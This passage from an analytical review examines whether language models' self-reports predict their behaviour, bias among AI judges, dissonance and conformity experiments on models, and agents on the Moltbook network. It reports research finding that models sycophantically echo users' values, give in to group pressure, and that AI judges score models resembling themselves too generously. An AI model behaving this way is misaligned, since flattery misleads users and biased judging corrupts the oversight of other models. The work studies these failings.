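| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
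| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the models behaved differently in ways observers could see. The self-reports mostly didn't reflect these differences. Guardedness is the clearest case because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it about two standard deviations below the average model on guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it a little below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

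### The exception, and a correction for noise

Verbosity had the highest correlation with people's ratings, 0.40, and even that may be an underestimate. Each model's score from people was based on a median of 37 ratings, and noise in those ratings pulls the correlation towards zero. Contreras estimated the noise by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. The reliability of people's verbosity scores was only 0.31.

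Charles Spearman proposed the standard correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(r_self × r_people)

r is the observed correlation, and the other two terms are the reliabilities of the self-reports and of people's ratings. The self-reports hardly varied between runs, so their reliability was 0.994, while the reliability of people's ratings was 0.31. The denominator is √(0.994 × 0.31) ≈ 0.56, which is the highest correlation we would normally expect with ratings this noisy. The corrected value is 0.40 / 0.56 ≈ 0.71, which is the correlation we would expect if people's ratings were free of noise.

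The same correction leaves the other four factors between −0.18 and 0.26, so noisy ratings don't explain why those self-reports failed.

The corrected correlation of 0.71 is too uncertain to rely on. The 95 percent confidence interval for the observed 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. Comparing the models on one request at a time gives better evidence for a link. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 requests, with an average of 0.22.

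Scores on the verbosity scale were almost unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (0.12) and somewhat more related to how often it offered further help (0.35), so it is also unclear what the scale predicts. Contreras suggests that training rewards caution more than elaboration, so models present themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are. This explanation is plausible but untested.

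### When the judge is also a model

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the scale worked.

Noise could explain only part of the difference. The people's scores averaged over 300 replies and the judges' over 2,500, but correcting for unreliability raises the correlation of 0.18 only to 0.26. The correlation between the judges' scores and the self-reports rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so a shared preference for long or heavily formatted replies doesn't explain it. Contreras suspects that the models have learned a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

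Something other than real responsiveness seems to connect the self-reports to the judges' ratings. Suppose that real responsiveness alone explained all the agreement between the scores, and that it correlated *a* with self-reports, *b* with the judges' ratings and *c* with people's ratings. Self-reports and people's ratings would then correlate *ac*. The product of the other two correlations, *ab* × *bc* = *ab*²*c*, can't be larger than *ac* because *b*² is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but it was 0.18.

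With only 25 models, though, the shortfall could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. A direct test of 0.53 against 0.18 gave p = 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for the five factors tested. Contreras had also found that an earlier version of the analysis failed to reverse-score some items, and fixing this error weakened the result. The finding is therefore a reason to check for shared bias, but it does not establish that such bias exists.

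Other studies give firmer evidence that model judges share errors with the models they rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Keeping judges from rating their own developer's models, as Contreras did, may therefore not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different vendors agreed with one another more than with human labels.

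This affects any study in which a model scores the outcome, including Geng and colleagues' border task. When people check a sample of the scores, the sample should include every model being compared, because a judge may score one model accurately and another too generously. Where possible, researchers should use an outcome that needs no judge, such as whether the border agent approved an application. They can also compare a judge's scores with simple counts to see what the judge is responding to. The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, while people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44.

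### What 25 models and 20 requests can show

The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings is 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even moderate agreement on average. This average is more certain than any single factor's correlation in the table, because the intervals for individual factors extend roughly 0.35 to 0.45 either side of the estimate. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and more if many came from the same developers.

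The choice of requests matters too. When Contreras used only the four requests aimed at each factor, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings rose from −0.14 to 0.35 for guardedness and fell from 0.18 to −0.42 for responsiveness. Four requests are too few to trust either of these new correlations, but a different set of 20 might well have changed the result for at least one factor.

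Contreras concludes that self-report and open-ended behaviour are largely unconnected in current models. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that ratings of general statements do not predict how models answer chat requests. Even two kinds of self-report written for the same 12 tendencies, rated statements and multiple-choice situations, ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). Models may answer surveys differently from how they answer users.

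### When self-reports do predict conduct

Kraus's finding about specific questions suggests a remedy. Kocielnik and colleagues compared Big Five items with items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's actions follow from their intentions to take those particular actions. Before a card game with risky choices, for example, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in that game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. They tested 11 models on four tasks. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and checked whether its answers and behavior changed together across 54 conditions.

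When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items correlated 0.40 with conduct on average across three of the tasks, much as intentions do in people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. The researchers then put the questionnaire in one conversation and the task in another:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stating confidence accurately | 0.67 | 0.53 |
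| Agreeing with a mistaken group | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risky card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The collapse in the second row occurred because each questionnaire asked about one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever one they had just read about. Removing the questionnaire from the context window left the models' stated intentions fairly stable but changed how often they went along with the group, so the questionnaire had been influencing the conduct it was supposed to predict. A company that wants to know how an agent will behave later should therefore ask the questions in one conversation and observe the conduct in another.

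On the implicit bias task, a model gave more stereotyped answers in the conditions where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with human psychology, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show more of it. A company that relied on the stated intention would still choose wrongly. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive overall link between what they said and what they did when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the link to behavior.

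Even when a model predicts its own behavior correctly, it may not be using knowledge of itself in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The predictions correlated 0.04 with the measured rates, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves worked at least as well as the model's own. Such predictions could help a company guess which situations cause trouble for AI assistants, but they are of little use for choosing between two assistants.

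Other researchers have matched the questionnaire and the behaviour test more closely, with similar results. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built its scenarios from the questionnaire statements, but the self-reports of 25 models still often failed to predict how the models ranked in those scenarios. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and conduct in scenarios. The largest gap was in acting rashly when upset. Models often reported more of this than they showed, so their self-descriptions are not always flattering. A gap in level is less serious than a failure to predict rankings, because if every model overstated its rashness by the same amount, the questionnaire would still rank them correctly.

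### Values in real conversations

All of these studies rely on tasks that researchers invented. Developers can also study what their models do for actual users, which removes the worry that a model is responding to a test. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement rather than mainly facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named the values in the reply. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence the response, so advice to reshape a disappointing job might count as valuing personal agency.

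This produced 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. Other values depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 percent of conversations, typically when the user wanted something harmful.

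Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8 percent of the time. That is reassuring about the labels, but it doesn't show whether a value came from the model or from the user's request. Someone who asks how to deal with an intrusive mother-in-law, for example, has more or less asked for advice on healthy boundaries. In supportive replies to users who had expressed a value, the model expressed the same value 20.1 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery.

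In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* went further towards separating the model's values from the user's, by controlling statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations, divided about equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude marked each of 339 broad values as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and found four main dimensions, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution.

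Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14. Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations. The four dimensions together capture 15 percent of the variation that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The site also reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels.

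Anthropic notes that the profiles match what users and staff had already said about the models, which is some evidence that the labels reflect real behaviour. The controls can't fully isolate the model's contribution because users choose which model to use, and someone who wants harsh criticism of a business plan may choose Opus 4.7 for that reason. Requests in the same category can also differ. Two can both count as "feedback on a business plan" even if one comes from a nervous beginner and the other from an investor. Anthropic could test how much is due to the model by sending identical requests to all three models. For languages, it could send careful translations of one request, although a translation may also carry different expectations about politeness.

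### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that activates an agent at intervals to read the site and decide whether to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Within days of the site's opening, agents appeared to be founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this as spontaneous behaviour, although people had set up the agents.

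Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to identify which agents were acting on their own. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post will disturb that pattern. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their average. Li classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 percent) and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced (54.8 percent). None of the six viral phenomena Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

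Timing is an indirect measure. An agent can follow its schedule and still post only what its owner's file tells it to. A technical interruption can also make an autonomous agent look irregular. A security breach shut Moltbook down for 44 hours, and one interval of that length among thirty of four hours gives a ratio of about 1.3. Li used the shutdown as a check and found irregular timing in 87.7 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward. That fits with their owners being closely involved, since an owner had to reconnect each agent by hand.

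*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the owners' influence more directly. It matched 10,659 agents to their owners' Twitter accounts and compared the two sets of posts on 43 features. Most were counts, such as how often words from a list on cryptocurrency or anger appeared per 1,000 words, and one was a political score assigned by Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 37 features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The correlations were small, with a median of about 0.07, but they disappeared when the researchers paired agents with random owners. The study also used at most ten tweets per owner, which is a very noisy sample.

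The resemblance could come from the owner's instructions, earlier conversations, documents on the owner's computer, or owners writing the posts themselves. Luo and colleagues found that it persisted among agents with no public biography, which they take as evidence that explicit instructions aren't the whole explanation. But an owner can leave the biography blank and still write detailed private instructions, which the researchers couldn't see. They also removed accounts with suspicious timing, and most of the correlations remained. However, the median agent had only two posts, so at least half of the agents had no variation in timing to examine.

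*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that, over 40 days and 1.3 million posts, 97.9 percent of agents on Moltbook never posted in a community that matched their biography. This doesn't necessarily show a gap between what agents say about themselves and what they do, because owners can supply the biography. Also, 92.5 percent of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, so an agent described as a philosopher could have discussed philosophy anywhere. The paper's more useful finding is that agents ignored general advice such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in their checklist. This suggests that much of what agents did on Moltbook depended on how their instructions were written.

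The agents are not independent participants either. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed.

To separate the owner's influence from the model's, researchers could take a set of owners' files, run each one on several models, and show all the agents the same posts in a private copy of the site. The owners would be the better explanation if the agents' opinions depended on the file and not on the model, and the model would be the better explanation if agents with the same model reached the same opinions despite having different files.

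## Experiments on changing a model's stated attitudes

Running one owner's file on several models would be an experiment on what shapes an agent's opinions. Psychologists have run experiments to change people's attitudes since the 1950s, and several teams have now tried their procedures on language models. In the most disputed procedure, researchers have a model write an essay for one side of a question and then ask for its opinion.

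### The induced-compliance experiment in people

In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that they try to relieve the discomfort, sometimes by changing an attitude to fit something they have already done. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the classic test from 1959. Festinger and James Carlsmith gave participants a boring task and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task more favourably than those paid $20. In Festinger's theory, this is because $20 was a good reason to lie, while people paid only $1 found it easier to decide that the task wasn't so bad. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* later rebuilt the experiment with simulated agents.

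Later researchers varied how much choice participants felt they had, instead of how much they were paid. In the *induced-compliance* experiment, participants write an essay against their own view, such as students arguing for higher tuition fees. The researcher reminds one group that they are free to refuse and simply tells the other group to write. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group's attitudes will shift more toward the essay's position, because participants in the second group can attribute the essay to the order and so feel less conflict between what they wrote and what they believe.

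Choice matters because writing an essay can also persuade the writer by bringing good arguments to mind. Both groups write the essay, so this kind of persuasion should affect them equally, and a difference between them needs some other explanation. Dissonance is one possible explanation, and Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is another. It holds that people work out their attitudes by observing what they do, much as an onlooker would. A student who freely defended higher fees might conclude "I suppose I half agree with this" without feeling any discomfort.

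Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's attitudes shift more towards a position they argue for when they are free to refuse the task. Most psychologists had accepted this for decades, though the evidence came from small experiments. The replication was modelled on a 1983 experiment with 30 people in three groups, but 39 labs recruited 4,898 people for it. Students who argued for higher fees moved about one point towards that position on a nine-point scale, and they ended up less opposed than students who wrote about something neutral. Being free to refuse made almost no difference to the shift (d below 0.05).

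Critics replied that the manipulation was too weak, since students in the low-choice group rated their own freedom at about the midpoint of the scale. A reanalysis found that students who felt freer also changed their attitudes more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that students with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and also resist changing them, which would produce the same correlation. They also found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups felt even freer. The choice effect in humans may still be real, but it is too uncertain to be a reliable standard for comparing models.

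### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the experiment on GPT-4o in the autumn of 2024, using the ChatGPT website with memory turned off. In Study 1, GPT-4o wrote one essay in each of 150 runs, with 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control.

In the prompt for the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that they were preparing materials for a future study and that it could freely choose which side to take. They added that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. After GPT-4o had written about 600 words, the researchers announced an unrelated task and told it to give its "true perceptions" without relying on the essay. It then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on overall leadership, effect on Russia, economic policy and vision. The researchers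 asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so the context window contained the essay but not the other ratings.

GPT-4o's average across the four ratings was 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after it wrote an essay in favor of Putin, at the mean (0.00) after the control essay, and 1.03 standard deviations below the mean after it wrote an essay against him.

Study 2 had 900 runs and added a no-choice version of each prompt, which ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The average ratings were:

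| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between "for" and "against" (d) | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Compared with the control essay under the same choice condition, choice increased the shift in ratings by 0.29 after the favourable essay and by 0.27 after the hostile one. The unadjusted ratings suggest a much larger difference between the two essays, partly because ratings were slightly higher with choice even after the control essay. The similar increases, in opposite directions, support Lehr and colleagues' interpretation, since a prompt that merely made the model rate more generously would have raised both ratings.

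The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when given a choice and was therefore more persuaded by them. They had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 Putin essays for quality and for how favourable they were. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. The team later got the same result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, so the effect probably isn't specific to Putin.

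Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as far larger than any in research on people. That is true when they are measured by d, which is the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. But 150 answers from one model vary much less than answers from 150 people would, so the same change gives a much larger d.

The effect looks more ordinary in the raw ratings. In the choice condition, the leadership rating was 1.5 points higher after the favourable essay than after the hostile one. The two essays had roughly equal and opposite effects, so each moved the rating by about 0.75 points, an eighth of the distance from 1 to 7. In the replication, the students' ratings moved about one point on a nine-point scale, also an eighth of its range. The comparison is rough, because the topics differ and the students' figure compares their own ratings before and after, but it gives little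 reason to think that the essay moved GPT-4o much further than it would move a person.

### Dissonance, or text in the context window?

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", arguing that a choice can only matter if someone made it. They don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious or feels discomfort, and they think the pattern is most likely a kind of mimicry that emerged from training on human language.

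Lehr and colleagues accept that a context-window effect may explain part of the result. After a model writes 600 words in praise of Putin, that praise is in its context window, and language models tend to continue in the tone of the text so far. The effect would have to explain a large part of the result, because about three-quarters of the gap between the two essays appeared even when the model had no choice. But they argue that it can't explain the remaining quarter, since the praise is in the context window whether or not the model chose to write it.

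Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, point out that the choice instruction is in the context window too. Everything a model writes depends on its context, so they argue that the context window is how any such effect comes about, not a rival to some other explanation. They add that arbitrary changes in formatting can alter a model's answers dramatically, and that nothing in the experiment distinguishes the effect of choice from the effects of such changes. GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating when its persona was reformatted as a bulleted list, which is no reason to credit it with a sense of self.

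The researchers also ran Study 1 three more times, varying who wrote the essay. In half the conditions GPT-4o wrote it, as before, and in the other half they pasted an essay into the user's message. The first run used the chat website, the second used the API, and the third presented the whole exchange as a single block of text. Each time, the ratings shifted toward the essay's side, whoever had written it. A theory about reconciling one's attitudes with one's own conduct doesn't explain a shift that also follows someone else's essay.

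In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human, saying they claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. They also present new data that they say "invalidate" the evidence from the three reruns.

The reruns are good evidence that an essay can shift GPT-4o's stated attitudes even if GPT-4o didn't write it. They are weaker evidence against a special effect of authorship, because people's attitudes also shift after they read other people's essays. The useful comparison is between the sizes of the two shifts, because a larger shift after the model's own essay would still need explaining. Cummins and colleagues also didn't vary whether the model was given a choice, so they left the most interesting part of the original result untested.

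The original test of choice has its own weakness because its two prompts differ in several ways. The choice prompt includes a reason for wanting a particular essay and a request for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader". The no-choice prompt includes no such reason, uses the word "must", and ends with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin". Choice may have increased the shift, or insistence may have reduced it by making the model's later ratings more guarded. Testing a plain request, with neither a choice nor an order, would help to show which.

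With only one wording of each kind, even 900 runs say little about choice in general.

Choice could also affect the model's rating without any drive for consistency. A language model learns from human text what different kinds of people tend to say. People who volunteer to praise Putin probably like him more than people who praise him under orders. A model continuing a transcript in which the assistant volunteered should therefore give a more favourable rating, because such a writer would be likely to give one. This resembles Bem's self-perception theory more than Festinger's dissonance theory, since the model infers the assistant's attitude from its behaviour, as an onlooker would.

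GPT-4o may also have learned the finding itself, since Lehr and colleagues deliberately used an instruction typical of dissonance experiments. Textbooks have long reported that free choice increases the shift, and GPT-4o's results match that claim better than those of the largest experiment on people, which found no difference.

### Designs that would separate the explanations

Suppose that we want to compare three explanations. The first is that the tone of the essay carries over into the ratings. The second is that the difference between choice and no choice comes from particular phrases in the prompts. The third is that the model has learned a human pattern of staying consistent with what it has freely done. They make different predictions about four changes to the experiment:

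| Change | Tone carries over | Particular phrases | Learned consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else writes the essay | Same shift | Choice wording still matters | Smaller shift, and choice stops mattering |
| Delete the essay but keep a record of writing it | Most of the shift disappears | Depends on which phrases remain | Much of the shift remains |
| Use many wordings of choice and of command | No consistent difference | Difference varies or reverses | Choice gives the larger shift in nearly all |
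| Put a long unrelated task before the ratings | Shift probably shrinks | No clear prediction | Shift remains while the record does |

Researchers need to combine the first change with the choice manipulation. They could tell the model either that another writer freely chose to praise Putin or that the writer was ordered to, and paste in the same essay both times. If the choice and no-choice conditions differ as much as they do when GPT-4o is the writer, the difference has nothing to do with the model's own conduct.

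If researchers remove the whole exchange, all three explanations predict no shift, so the result cannot distinguish between them. They therefore need to remove the essay but leave a sentence such as "You chose to write an essay in favour of Putin". They should also try keeping the essay and deleting the request.

Researchers can test whether a person's new attitude lasts by measuring it again after a delay. Time alone doesn't change a language model, so a saved conversation will produce the same ratings next month if the company hasn't updated the model. The closest equivalent to a delay is to add other text between the essay and the ratings. If an agent keeps notes, researchers could also start a new session, where any remaining shift would depend on how the notes describe the essay.

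None of this distinguishes learned consistency from the simpler explanation that the model predicts what a volunteer would say. Researchers could test the two explanations by having the model rate Putin before it writes. Dissonance requires an existing attitude that the essay contradicts, so a clearly negative first rating should still allow a large shift after a favourable essay. If the model is instead inferring the writer's opinion from the transcript, an explicit rating a few lines earlier is better evidence than the essay, and the shift should be smaller. The first rating would also show whether GPT-4o starts close to neutral. If it doesn't, one of the two essays in the original experiment agreed with its starting view, and dissonance theory gives no reason for that essay to change its rating.

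### Telling a model that a view is its own

Nobody appears to have repeated the choice experiment on a later model. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), which tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max. They answered on a seven-point scale, and for most models the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly.

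In one experiment, Wang and Koch picked a position that the model had not favoured and inserted it into a new prompt. They described it as the model's previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. They counted the model as committed if it then gave this position a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

GPT-4o committed 91 percent of the time when the prompt called the position its own, 44 percent when the prompt called it the user's, and 17 percent when the prompt called it another AI's. This counts against the claim by Cummins and colleagues that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because GPT-4o clearly responded to the label. But the effect did not depend on anything GPT-4o had done, since it had never given the answer in question. So if there is an analogue of a self here, researchers can create it by adding a few words to a prompt.

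Those words mattered a good deal. The sentence began "Note that your previous answer was", and Wang and Koch tested it with and without "Note that" and "your" on 20 of the dilemmas. GPT-4o committed 81 percent of the time with both, 24 percent with "your" alone, 13 percent with "Note that" alone, and 11 percent with neither. Wang and Koch conclude from the combined results of four models that "your" produces the effect. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough. But in GPT-4o neither phrase had much effect without the other, and GPT-5.4 and its smaller version hardly responded to either. A theory of human commitment would not predict that adding "Note that" makes such a difference in GPT-4o.

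The effect was also much weaker in most of the other models. When the prompt called the position their own, GPT-5.4 committed 12 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19 percent and Qwen-3.7-Max 42 percent. All of them still committed more often to an answer presented as their own than to another AI's, but in GPT-5.4 the gap was only 5 percentage points. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* found a similar decline in a different effect. People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, but GPT-5.2 did so much less than GPT-4o. The essay effect may therefore be smaller in today's models, and it would be unwise to assume it is still close to its original size.

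Wang and Koch then gave the committed models an argument for their original answer. Six of the eight kept the planted position in 26 to 42 percent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47 percent and the small Qwen-2.5 in 86 percent. Wang and Koch compare this with how people defend a position once they have committed to it. But the second prompt was fresh and repeated the sentence containing the planted position. A model with no commitment to defend could give the same answer again because that sentence was still influencing it. Leaving the sentence out of the second prompt would test this.

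### Views close to the model's own and far from it

In social judgement theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, a message's effect depends on how far it is from the listener's own position. People have a *latitude of acceptance*, the range of views around their own that they find tolerable. They tend to move towards messages inside this range and reject messages well outside it. For example, someone who wants slightly lower taxes may be open to moderately lower taxes but not to abolishing tax.

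Wang and Koch gave each model its earlier answer and an argument for a position one to six points away. They measured how far the average answer moved towards that position, as a share of the distance. At distances of one or two points, the models closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap. At four points or more, they closed 7 to 24 percent. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models.

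Measuring movement as a share of the gap makes this pattern look more like a latitude of acceptance than it is. A model that always moved one point would close half of a two-point gap and a quarter of a four-point gap, both near the top of their ranges, without rejecting distant views at all. The theory predicts that the movement itself should shrink as the gap grows, so researchers should also report movement in points.

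Wang and Koch also use a stricter measure, the change in the probability of the exact position the argument recommends. When that position was four or more points from the model's initial one, the change was close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the recommended position no extra probability in any of 157 such trials. But a compromise also scores zero, so a person who moved from 2 to 4 after an argument for 6 would appear unmoved. Together, the two measures suggest that the models often shift somewhat towards a distant view but almost never adopt it.

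The theory also allows people to differ in how much they tolerate, and the models differed too. Wang and Koch estimated that responses changed at a distance of about 2.3 to 3.6 points in older or smaller models and 4.0 to 4.6 in newer ones, so the newer models were open to a wider range of views. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fit the theory, because it adopted distant positions more readily than close ones, and most readily those four points away.

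Weak arguments could have produced the same pattern, since it may be harder to write a good case for an extreme position. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity without telling it the distance. Controlling for these ratings, along with the arguments' length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by at most 19 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models under test, but human ratings would have to differ a lot from its ratings to overturn this result.

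On 17 factual items, by contrast, three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards a wrong answer at any distance. *Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) found something similar with 12 claims about health. The four models differed a lot in how easily conflicting evidence persuaded them, but they hardly moved on claims that were clearly false. A model therefore changes its stated view less readily when it has a well-established answer to begin with. A company that tests its model only on facts could easily underestimate how far users can move it on questions of value.

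### Agreeing with the group

It should also be hard to change a model's well-established answer by telling it that everyone else disagrees. Bose found this with Asch's line task, where the three models hardly conformed unless the prompt named the experiment. In October, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) studied cases where the answer is less certain in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon.

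The models filled a blank in ten sentences, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first completed each sentence 100 times in fresh conversations. GPT-6 Luna's most common word in the rainforest sentence was "relentless". The researchers called a word "preferred" if it appeared at least five times. Another model then supplied words that fitted the blank but had never appeared in those completions, and sorted them by whether they changed the sentence's meaning very little, partly or a lot.

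Next, the models chose between two of these words, along with two fillers. They did so 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word that the model chose less often. The measure of conformity is the difference:

Δₙ = sₙ − s₀

Here s₀ is the share of trials in which the model chose that word alone, and sₙ is the share after it read the answers of *n* others. With ten others, the average shifts for questions that included the model's favourite word were:

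| The other word in the pair | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Another preferred word | 49 |
| Never written, nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| Never written, partly different meaning | 24 |
| Never written, very different meaning | 0 |

Chance explains little of this shift. Because the researchers always picked the less popular word, chance alone should raise its share slightly on a second try. For two words that a model chooses equally often, the expected rise is about 4 points with 100 trials, far less than the observed 49. Repetition alone doesn't explain the shift either, because the prompt repeated the very different words just as often, with no effect. The shift varied widely between models: for pairs of preferred words, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

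In explaining conformity, psychologists distinguish *informational influence*, where people treat others' answers as evidence about what is right, from *normative influence*, where they go along to fit in even when they know better. Asch's participants went along with plainly wrong answers, which psychologists usually attribute to normative influence. The models showed little sign of normative influence, since they hardly ever went along with an answer far from their own. Their shifts between near-synonyms look more like informational influence, because following ten people who chose "ruthless" isn't a mistake if nothing in the sentence rules the word out.

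Rajasekaran and Vasileiou classify any shift towards a word the model never wrote as closer to normative influence. That seems too broad, since a model can also take other participants' choices as a hint that the word is a good one. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model that the other participants had picked their words at random. Their choices would then give no evidence about which word is good, so any remaining shift would need another explanation.

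The effect of group size was more humanlike. The models' average shift grew as the number of other participants rose to five, then barely changed. Asch found that conformity in people also levelled off, at a majority of about three.

People also conform much less when even one other person breaks with the majority. Wang and Koch tested for this effect in models by having a model discuss a moral dilemma with three copies of itself, each instructed to argue for a particular position. A single ally made a large difference to GPT-4o, as it does to people. The probability it assigned to its first answer rose by 0.27 when one copy agreed and two disagreed, and fell by 0.15 when all three disagreed. In Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two less capable models, this probability fell more steadily with each opponent.

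Some details don't fit the human pattern. GPT-4o became more confident when it had one ally against two opponents than when all three copies agreed with it, which raised its probability by only 0.13. Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4-mini did the same. Dissenting allies help people resist a majority, but there is no obvious reason for a divided group to be more reassuring than a unanimous one. Wang and Koch also conclude that more capable models are more independent, yet GPT-5.4 lost about as much confidence under unanimous opposition (0.38) as Phi-4 did (0.36).

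We would expect agreeable people to conform more, and Bose's models conformed more when a prompt described them as warm, cooperative and concerned with group harmony. When the experiment was named, this description raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the line task from almost none to 46 percent. But when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines, it conformed only 4 percent of the time. An agreeable person should go along with the group on both tasks, so Llama may have been reproducing what it had learned about Asch's participants. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed 97 percent of the time with lines and 86 percent with symbols, which is better evidence of a general tendency, although telling a model that it values group harmony comes close to telling it to agree.

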